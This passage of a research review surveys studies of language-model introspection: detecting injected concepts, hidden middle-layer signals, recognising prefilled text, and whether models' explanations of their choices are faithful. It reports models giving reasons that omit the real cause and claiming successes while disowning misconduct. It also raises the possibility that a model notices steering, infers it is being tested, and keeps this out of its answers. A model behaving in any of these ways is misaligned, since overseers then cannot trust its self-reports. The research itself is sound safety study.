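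After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo gave many false alarms. After DPO, it gave almost none and still detected some injections. The researchers then repeated parts of the training themselves. In the table, a positive number means the model said "yes" more often with an injection than without one.

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
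| Developers' DPO | +9.8 |
| Repeated DPO | +14.4 |
| Repeated DPO, preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Repeated DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| More supervised fine-tuning, on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The contrast between good and bad replies therefore seems to matter more than the good replies themselves. The subject of the replies made little difference. Training on any single type of data produced some ability, and the ability remained when any one type was left out.

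A possible explanation is that DPO makes a firm "no" the model's usual answer, so an injection can stand out. The strongest gate feature in Gemma fits this explanation because it responds much less to injections in the base version. But the evidence comes from two different models, and the researchers say they did not identify how post-training produces the change. They also found that removing the refusal direction raises detection.

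### Finding the position of an injection

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026, replaced the open question with a multiple-choice task. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers add a vector at one of these words or at none of them, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the probabilities of the first output token, so the model cannot draw on text it has already written, and the reply does not need a second model to grade it.

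Quite small models can do this task. Averaged over six sets of labels, Gemma 3 12B gave the right position in 66 per cent of injection trials, Qwen3 4B in 54 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers had selected these concepts because the models located them well in earlier trials. False alarms were far more common than in Lindsey's test. When nothing was injected, Gemma and Qwen still named a position about one time in ten, and Llama more than one time in three.

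The researchers found two groups of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The 32 gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. In one experiment, the researchers ran a prompt without an injection but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at, for example, word 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at word 7. The models then answered "7", the router heads' position, in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and "3", the gate heads' position, in 3 to 5 per cent.

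Both studies found that one part of the network affects whether the model reports anything and another affects what it reports, but they disagree about which components do this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single attention head was critical and that disabling whole attention layers made little difference. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. To name a position, a model has to carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. In Lindsey's version, the injection continues up to the reply, so the disturbance is already present where the model produces its answer. The shared term "gate" is also slightly misleading, because gate features favour "no", while gate heads can push the answer either way depending on their input.

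The September study also examined why models located some concepts better than others. Vectors for the better-located concepts changed the gate heads' input only slightly more (8 to 22 per cent more at the attention step), but these changes aligned considerably better (by 20 to 80 per cent) with the patterns those heads respond to. Random vectors of the same size did not work at all, so the models were not simply reacting to unusually large activations.

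### A signal that disappears before the answer

A model may detect an injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the opening message and a fixed reply. They stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected anything, so any trace of the concept had to come from stored activations. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of sampling replies.

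With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8 per cent. Documents of similar length that discussed gardening or the history of human introspection, or contained only Latin filler text, helped much less.

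Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. Signs of the injection first appeared around layer 48 of 64. The provisional probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, a signal that an overseer who read only the answers would miss.

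The gain from adding the document, from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, does not extend to every model. The document led Llama 3.3 70B to claim to detect injections without helping it detect them. The plain question already worked well, with 75.2 per cent of the probability on the right answer, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Adding the document lowered this to 37.9 per cent because the model now said "yes" 97 per cent of the time without an injection, more often than it did with one.

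Describing the intervention accurately didn't help much either. Qwen did about as well when told falsely that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. In nearly every case, it did better than with the accurate description when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. But a model can answer that question just because a concept is prominent, without detecting that anyone put it there.

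In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. The researchers measured success in bits of mutual information, or how much the answer reveals about the injection. A perfect score would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and random answers would score zero. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66. Recognition varied widely between concepts. With the explanatory document, the model nearly always recognised "programming", but it also gave that answer 43 per cent of the time overall. It almost never recognised "cats" or "bread".

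Pearson-Vogel and colleagues see these results as evidence against a general disturbance, since noise alone would not let the model identify which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the test shows only that a concept's influence persists, not that the model recognises it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Across the 24 prompts they tried on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, those that improved detection also tended to improve the model's choice of concept (a correlation of 0.68), which they take as a sign that both tasks draw on a common capacity. But with the prompt that scored best for choosing the concept, the model detected injections no better than chance, and the correlation was not significant in two larger models.

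### Whether injection merely favours "yes"

The simplest sceptical explanation is that an injection confuses the model and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Since the model usually answers "no" to "do you detect an injected thought?", a general shift towards "yes" would look like detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test by Godet, who found that steering Mistral 22B shifted its answers towards "yes" by similar amounts when it was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

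Other models did not show such a general shift. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no change on questions with an obvious answer. But on questions that often trip models up, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by as much as 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, it rose more on these questions than on the question about injections.

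Questions that closely resemble the original one provide a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald asked the model under test whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whose activations it could not consult. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as it did about itself, so they based their conclusions on layers where the answers differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts, but part of the detection rate evidently comes from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

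Two findings are difficult to explain if injections only push a model towards answering "yes". If that push came from a single direction in activation space, moving the activations one way along it would favour "yes" and moving them the other way would favour "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected the difference between pairs of easily detected concepts in both directions, and the model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of pairs. Models can also identify the position of an injection. A general disturbance might make a model less likely to answer "none", but it would not lead the model to the right word out of ten. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* cites similar results from Hahami and colleagues, who found that yes-or-no tests partly measure a shift towards affirmative answers, but that models still showed some ability on a harder task with ten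 sentences.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* is harder to answer. They grant that models react to injections but question whether the reaction is about the model's own state. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, models that passed Lindsey's test could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the text they were reading. A model that responds the same way in both cases is detecting that something is odd, but not whether it is in its own processing or in the text.

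The September study partly answers this with a test that put the concept word itself among the ten labelled words instead of injecting a vector. The models rarely picked out the word's position, so they were not just responding to a word on a certain subject. But a single ordinary word in a list may not be strange enough to set off a general anomaly detector, so the test doesn't settle whether the models can tell odd activations from odd text. The study also argues that detecting an anomaly is introspective if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. That is right by Lindsey's first three criteria. But Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its state as its own, and a detector that cannot tell activations from text does not meet that requirement, however complex its circuit.

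### Concepts and states with a bearing on safety

Nearly all the concepts in these studies are harmless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and the September study both took theirs from common English words, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that its lists contain nothing sensitive or harmful. Lederman and Mahowald did include "weapon", "terrorist", "hostage" and "fraud", but their overall rates pool these with words such as "pizza" and "ballet". Comparing the rates for the two groups would be an easy way to test whether a dangerous subject makes a model less likely to report what it detects.

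Lindsey's results by category suggest that emotional weight does not prevent a model from detecting a concept. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns, which included "justice", "peace" and "betrayal". When he injected a vector for "shutdown", the model also claimed to have an emotional reaction, but he could not test that claim with this experiment.

However, a vector for "weapon" represents a subject, and a model can think about weapons while writing about a museum. An overseer would rather know whether the model is about to refuse, recognises a request as harmful or has acquired a tendency to cause harm. Thinking about a dangerous object is different from any of these states.

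Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closer to such a state in a small exploratory experiment on emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an emergently misaligned copy. They computed a vector from the differences between the two models' activations on a set of harmful requests and injected it into the original model. In a second version, the misaligned copy processed the first part of the conversation, and the original model continued from the copy's stored activations.

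The original model showed little sign of noticing either intervention. Its average probability of answering "yes" to the question about an injection rose by 2.0 percentage points with the vector and 0.8 with the swapped model. On ambiguous questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it rose by 16.6 and 11.9 points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore do not count the result as detection. The one exception was a prompt that asked in poetic language whether anything was "echoing" for the model. With this prompt, the vector raised the probability of "yes" by 32.9 points and hardly affected the ambiguous questions, but a single success among many prompts could easily be chance.

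This failure doesn't show that models are worse at detecting harmful states than harmless ones. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out, the vector may have captured some other effect of the fine-tuning. A misaligned tendency is also broader than a single topic like "cats", because it shows up in many kinds of behaviour. A fairer comparison would use a vector for an equally broad but harmless habit, such as writing formally.

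Even if models can reliably detect injected harm, they might not detect harm that arises naturally. The circuit in Gemma seems to respond to activations that don't fit the rest of the context. A concept that researchers plant in an unrelated conversation fits badly, which is presumably why the model can detect it. When a user asks for help with a weapon and the model moves towards refusing, that state fits the conversation, so an anomaly detector would have nothing to pick up. The same is true of a harmful tendency that training has made normal for the model. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural setting and that it is unclear how the results translate to ordinary use.

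The ability has a more immediate consequence for safety testing. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so some researchers propose steering its activations to prevent that recognition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn that such methods should not rely on the model failing to notice the steering. A model that notices might conclude that it is being tested, and its answers would not necessarily reveal this.

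If researchers injected a refusal direction and asked the model whether it felt inclined to refuse, the results would be hard to interpret. The vector might make the model decline to answer or deny having inner states, and either response would look like a failure to detect the injection. The ten-position task avoids much of this problem because it compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Researchers could run it with vectors for refusal, harmfulness and harmless habits at matched strengths to test whether models locate safety-relevant states as accurately as ordinary ones.

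## Recognising one's own words, harmless and harmful

A transcript does not show a model which words in its own turn it wrote. A prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's turn, has the same format as the model's natural output, and the model continues from either in the same way. But the two can leave different traces in the activations, because the words of a natural reply come from the model's own probabilities, while a prefill may contain words to which the model assigned very low probability. A model that later compared its stored predictions with the text could tell the two apart using information that an outside reader does not have.

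### An odd word in the model's turn

Lindsey looked for such a comparison with harmless material. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer himself with a random word. After a sentence about a crooked painting, for example, the answer might read "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

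This alone is not evidence of introspection, because anyone who reads the exchange can see that "bread" is a strange answer. The model could work out after the fact what it would have said and notice that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could check what it had computed before the word appeared, which Lindsey calls its prior "intention".

To find out which, Lindsey left the text unchanged but added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the prefilled word, then asked the same question. The model disowned the word less often. In one example, Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason why it had come to mind. It then called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it, although he did not count that reply as disowning the word.

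Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the matching vector with vectors for unrelated words. Adding the matching vector only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect, so it is not enough for "bread" to be prominent when the model answers. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, which it could not do if the injection had overwritten it. The results suggest that a model's answer about whether it meant a word depends on activations from before that word. The vectors came from moments when a model was about to discuss a concept, so adding one before the word plausibly creates a false record of a plan to say it.

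The injection might instead have changed how the model understood the sentence without stopping it from copying the words. "Bread" would then seem reasonable even to a model that worked out its answer afresh. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished prediction, and the experiment does not show exactly where the models fall. The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network, whereas Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one, even at each model's best layer and strength.

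A single reply in this experiment can be partly introspective and partly made up. The model's claim that it meant to say the word depended on an internal state, but it invented its explanation for the word.

### The same question about harmful text

Nguyen and colleagues asked Lindsey's question of ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,085 prompts from four collections used to test safety. Each model responded to every prompt twice, once freely and once by continuing harmful text that someone else had begun. The researchers then asked the model whether it had meant to give that response or had done so by accident. In separate runs, they asked whether anyone had tampered with the response.

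The models answered in their own words, and a small classifier sorted the answers. On the first question, a model claims its output if it says it meant it. On the second, it claims its output if it denies any tampering. The share of outputs that a model claims is its claim rate. Because some models claim almost everything and others almost nothing, Nguyen and colleagues measure recognition by a difference:

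recognition gap = claim rate on natural outputs − claim rate on prefilled outputs

For example, Qwen3-14B labelled 86.8 per cent of its natural outputs and 12.7 per cent of its prefilled ones as intended, a gap of 74.1 percentage points. The gap would be 100 for a model that labelled all its natural outputs and none of its prefilled ones as intended, and zero for one that labelled both as intended equally often. The table gives the results for the first question, covering only prompts where the prefill changed the response from safe to harmful or the reverse, as judged by a separate safety model.

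| Model | Prompts | Natural outputs claimed (%) | Prefilled outputs claimed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 454 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 437 | 43.2 | 8.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 492 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 422 | 14.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 384 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 456 | 86.8 | 12.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 119 | 84.0 | 50.4 | 33.6 |
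| Gemma 3 4B | 293 | 67.9 | 77.1 | −9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 400 | 41.2 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 293 | 45.1 | 28.0 | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3 per cent of the prefilled outputs. This figure is hard to interpret without the claim rate on natural outputs for comparison. Qwen3-4B claimed the fewest prefilled outputs, but it also disowned about 86 per cent of what it had written itself. The question offers "an accident" as an easy answer, and a model that tends to apologise when questioned will choose it whether or not it wrote the text.

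The three smallest models did poorly, and Gemma 3 4B claimed prefilled outputs more often than its own. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only models with at least 8 billion parameters claim their own outputs more often than prefilled ones. But for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B it is small but about four standard errors above zero. Size alone therefore does not explain which models recognise their outputs.

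The figures for Qwen3-32B are the least reliable. Elsewhere in the study, 62 per cent of its responses to 584 of the same prompts were harmful after a prefill, compared with 3 per cent without one. This implies that the prefill changed well over 300 responses, far more than the 119 in the table.

Among prefilled responses that turned out harmful, the share that models claimed as their own ranged from 5.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B to 75.2 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, a model of about the same size. Qwen3-32B claimed 47.3 per cent, although it almost never gave harmful responses without a prefill. It could have correctly denied writing nearly all of them without any introspection, by answering on the assumption that an assistant like it would have refused.

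### What counts as a claim

The right answer to "did you mean to say that?" is less clear here than in Lindsey's test, where someone else supplied the whole response. Nguyen and colleagues supplied only the opening, and the model wrote the rest. In one example, the opening was about a system for delaying political emails. Qwen3-14B went on to describe how the system would work, then reported that it had meant to say this. The report was wrong about the opening but arguably right about the description, which the software had drawn from the model's own probabilities.

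Some answers that the classifier counted as claims are also doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the claims about prefilled outputs by type, this time across all the prompts. Of the Qwen models' claims, 62.5 per cent restated the model's ethical principles. The published example of this type is a statement from Qwen3-4B that it does not create explicit or inappropriate content, which sounds more like a denial than a claim. Plain statements that the output was intentional made up 10.6 per cent of Qwen's claims, 3.3 per cent of Llama's and none of Gemma's. The classifier agreed fairly well with human labels (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but even evasive answers had to be labelled "claims" or "rejects". The average of 25.3 per cent may therefore overstate how often models knowingly stand by harmful text.

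### Asking about tampering instead

The question about tampering has a clearer answer, since someone had put words into the model's turn. But the models that did best on the first question did no better than chance on this one. Across all prompts, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B denied tampering almost 100 per cent of the time, with or without a prefill, so their gaps were zero. Qwen3-14B typically said that it had not meant to write a harmful passage, but denied tampering when asked about it in a separate run.

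Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did show some recognition. On prompts where the prefill changed the safety of the response, their gaps between prefilled outputs and their own were 24.1 and 26.6 points. But across all prompts, Llama still denied tampering for 83.4 per cent of prefilled outputs and Gemma 3 12B for 70.9 per cent. On the largest collection of prompts, Gemma 3 27B suspected tampering more often in its own outputs than in prefilled ones, by 11.8 points.

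If the models had a record of which words they had chosen, it should help them answer both questions. The different results suggest that the wording matters a great deal. "Was it an accident?" is likely to prompt an apology for a bad reply, and a model can apologise without knowing where the reply came from. To answer yes to "Did anyone tamper?", a model has to make an accusation, which an assistant rarely has reason to do. A model could also detect something odd and still deny tampering, just as some models deny an injected thought despite a signal for "yes" in their middle layers. Nobody has looked for such a signal in these answers, so it is unclear whether the Qwen models detect nothing or detect something and do not report it.

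A change of personality also affected the models' answers to the two questions differently. Nguyen and colleagues told five models to be gullible, insecure and quick to assume they were mistaken. The Qwen models still denied tampering at least 99.9 per cent of the time. But Qwen3-14B's gap on the intention question fell from 41.8 points over all prompts to −2.9, and Llama 3.1 8B now claimed only about 8 per cent of its outputs, whether or not someone else had begun them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models' answers therefore do not come from a fixed assistant persona. The recognition gap is also fragile, since a short personality description was enough to remove it. The models may still have had the relevant information, because an instruction to doubt themselves could stop them from using it.

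### Disowned because foreign or because harmful

The main problem with the recognition gap is that it compares different kinds of text. Most of the natural outputs are refusals or other safe replies, while the prefilled outputs behind the largest gaps are harmful. A model that labelled every refusal as its own and every harmful passage as not its own would score close to 100, even if it could not otherwise tell which outputs it had written. A second model could probably score as high from the transcript, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test one.

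The prompts left out of the table provide a first check. Someone else had also written the start of these responses, but this did not change their safety, usually because the response was safe either way. Qwen3-14B claimed 63.4 per cent of these prefilled outputs, and its gap was only 18.3 points, compared with 74.1 where the prefill changed the response's safety. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 11.1 points instead of 42.2. If the models mainly recognised words they had not written, each model's two gaps should have been closer to each other. However, a model that returns to a safe reply after the prefill may take the question to be about the part it wrote itself, so the comparison is not conclusive.

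Nguyen and colleagues then ran a more direct control with harmless prefills. They took a model's own answers to questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the printing press, cut each to the length of the harmful prefill, and inserted it as the reply to one of the safety prompts. The inserted text was in the model's own style, but the model would not have given it in reply to that prompt. The gap should disappear if the model disowns text because it is harmful, and remain if the model recognises that someone else put the text there.

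| Model | Gap with harmful prefill (points) | Gap with harmless prefill (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 34.2 |

These gaps cover all the prompts, so Qwen3-14B's starting point is 41.8 points, not 74.1. With harmless text, the gap vanished for both Qwen models. Qwen3-14B said it had meant 84.1 per cent of the harmless responses, about the same as for its natural outputs. The model with the study's best recognition score therefore seems to have recognised harm rather than authorship. This fits the study's finding that removing the refusal direction nearly closes the gap.

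The Gemma models kept their gaps, and Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' recognition does not depend on harmful content. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the models recognised text they had not chosen. A paragraph about photosynthesis doesn't answer a question about fraud, so anyone who saw the two together could sensibly conclude that "it was an accident". The Gemma models may have rejected the harmless text because it was irrelevant. That would also explain why Gemma 3 27B rejected it more often than the harmful text, most of which at least addressed the prompt. A better control would use harmless text that answers the question in a way the model would not have chosen.

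Lindsey's method could also distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could take a harmful prefill, inject the matching concept into the activations before it, and ask whether the model meant what it wrote. If the model then claimed the text more often, its answer would depend on a record of what it had been about to say. If it disowned the text just as often, it would probably be doing so because the content is harmful.

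### Harmless preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used on-topic text of this kind. They wanted to avoid cases where a model disowns text because of its safety training, so they asked about trivial preferences, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 such questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only those on which the model made the same choice every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, including three outside the Claude and Gemini families (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3).

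The researchers then inserted text that argued either for or against the model's usual choice. They put it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply. After the model had responded, they asked whether it had written all its earlier text or someone had inserted some of it. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without writing out any reasoning first.

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never gave that answer about text that was entirely its own. It therefore missed most of these insertions but was reliable when it did report one. Wang and colleagues average the share of insertions a model catches and the share of its own text it correctly claims, a measure called balanced accuracy. For insertions in the reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored about 68 per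 cent ((35 + 100) / 2), where guessing would give 50.

Four of the eight models detected almost nothing. One was Gemma 3 27B, which had the largest gap in Nguyen and colleagues' harmless control. Gemma took inserted text for its own when the text answered the question. The questions in the two studies differed, but this supports the idea that Gemma had rejected the text about photosynthesis because it was off-topic.

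Text without harmful content can still contain clues that it was inserted. In a further test, the odds that Opus 4.5 would call the insertions foreign were almost five times as high when other models had reworded them without changing the argument. An outsider who knew how Opus writes could use the same clue, so this kind of detection doesn't require privileged access. In one comparison, letting Opus reason in writing before answering also raised its balanced accuracy on opposing insertions in the reasoning from 72 to 96 per cent. In these written judgements, it nearly always cited the unusual format of the inserted reasoning, which appeared in the visible reply. The gain therefore looks more like a result of careful reading than of access to a record of its earlier predictions.

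### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues distinguish detection, when a model says that text is not its own, from resistance, when it returns to its usual answer despite the text. Suppose a model prefers indie games, but someone inserts an opening into its reply that praises blockbusters. If the model still chooses indie games and later says that the whole reply was its own, it has resisted the insertion without detecting it.

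In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either detected the insertion or resisted it, but not both. When the insertion was an earlier reply, the model resisted without detecting it in 28 per cent of trials and detected it without resisting in 4 per cent. When the insertion was the start of an answer, the model resisted without detecting it in 12 per cent and detected it without resisting in 28 per cent. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

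Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Every model was much more likely to resist text that opposed its preference than text that agreed with it. For Opus 4.5, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference, while the odds of detection were less than twice as high. Rewording by another model had a large effect on detection and almost none on resistance. A model can resist simply because its preference is strong enough to override the inserted text. In about 40 per cent of the replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position.

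Resisting foreign text and detecting it are also distinct when the text is harmful. A model that refuses to continue a harmful passage has resisted it, but may still believe that it wrote the opening. A model that continues the passage and later reports that the opening was foreign did not necessarily know this while it was writing. Wang and colleagues asked about the text only after the model had finished its reply, so the model may not have noticed anything until then.

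### Claiming successes and disowning misconduct

When models judge whether they wrote a longer transcript, their answers depend on more than authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models records of agents trying to fix faults in real software, some successfully and some not. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify the successful ones as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 identified almost nothing as its own, rejecting even most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at separating its own software work from other models' but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

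A model that tends to claim successes might also disown its own misconduct, because harmful conduct is a failure by the standards of post-training. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar bias, with models predicting less misbehaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the 14 models could not all have written the original turns, so the score measures how well a model notices a turn that does not belong rather than how well it recognises its own writing.

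Models almost never pointed out unprompted that a turn was not theirs. When the researchers simply asked them to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so. In one case, the assistant boasted about committing fraud in an inserted turn, and Opus 4.5 refused to continue, objecting that it would not say such things. The objection was correct, but it was based on the turn's content, so another model could have made the same objection about Opus.

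Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 continue transcripts in which an AI agent had already taken seriously harmful actions. In 88 per cent of cases, Opus then correctly said that the earlier turns were not its own. But it is difficult to get Opus to behave so badly without a prefill, so the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written itself. They therefore could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own harmful turns. If it also denied writing those 88 per cent of the time, its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

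Its record of no false positives on harmless preferences does not settle the question, because a model has no safety reason to disown a preference for blockbuster games. Researchers could make the missing comparison with emergently misaligned models, which write harmful replies without a prefill. They could show such a model its own harmful replies alongside equally harmful ones inserted by someone else, and check whether it disowns only the inserted ones.

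## Explaining one's own decisions and refusals

An explanation is a claim about what caused a decision. If a model's explanation for refusing a request is that someone could get hurt, this implies that the model would have been more willing to help without that risk. Researchers therefore have to check an explanation differently from a prediction or a detected concept, by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

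Researchers usually change the prompt in these studies. Most of the studies therefore test whether a model can tell which part of its input affected its output, rather than whether it can describe the computation between the two.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Early tests added a known influence to the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In a method that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If a model chooses B with the hint and another answer without it, the hint changed the answer. Models often followed such hints and then gave other reasons for their answers.

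The strongest models now rarely follow the hints, so the test produces few cases to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and reports that Claude Opus 4 was already beginning to ignore hints reliably. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Open models still follow hints when they answer without reasoning first. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models exam questions with hints, and online posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, with the user's opinion added. They then asked each model either whether its answer would change without the hint or why it had given that answer. The table shows how often the models attributed their answers to the hint.

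| Model and hint | "Would it change?", hint mattered (%) | "Would it change?", hint made no difference (%) | "Why?", hint mattered (%) | "Why?", hint made no difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99 | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19 | 1 | 38 | 3 |

The smaller model contradicted itself by nearly always agreeing that its answer would change without the hint, but hardly ever mentioning the hint when asked for its reasons. The larger model had some success recognising which exam hints had mattered, but none with opinions. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the larger model's transcripts, did better, recognising 62 per cent of the exam hints that had mattered, with 3 per cent false alarms. But Opus is more capable, and it could sometimes guess from whether the answer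 was correct, because correct answers were more common where the hint had made no difference.

A planted hint is also an unusually easy cause for a model to name. In a follow-up, Hase and Potts (2026) tested a training method meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

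### Causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE to study behaviour that arises without hints. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation of the behaviour.

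In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that took two numbers called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly described them as the limits of the function's output. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it.

CHIVE's written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues score models only on the measured effects of edits. They count a claimed cause as true if changing it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the rate moves by at most 15.

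In some of the cases, a model gives the wrong reason even though the prompt contains no hint for it to conceal. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the system moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position therefore mattered far more than its popularity, though popularity may have helped.

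### Whether an explanation helps anyone predict

An explanation can be useful even if it leaves something out. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. For example, a model might be given a short description of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer.

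For each of 7,000 questions, the researchers took a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two features. Five language models acted as readers and predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, once knowing only its original answer and once with its explanation as well. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

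NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose readers are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanations and 85 per cent with them. They have gained 5 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 25 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled readers on balance.

Explanations from all 18 models helped readers predict the models' answers. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. NSG falls short of 100 per cent partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 77.8 per cent, still far above the 35.6 per cent that its explanations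 achieved.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the replacements still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. For the Claude models, for example, NSG was 30.2 per cent with their own explanations and 28.0 per cent with those of other models.

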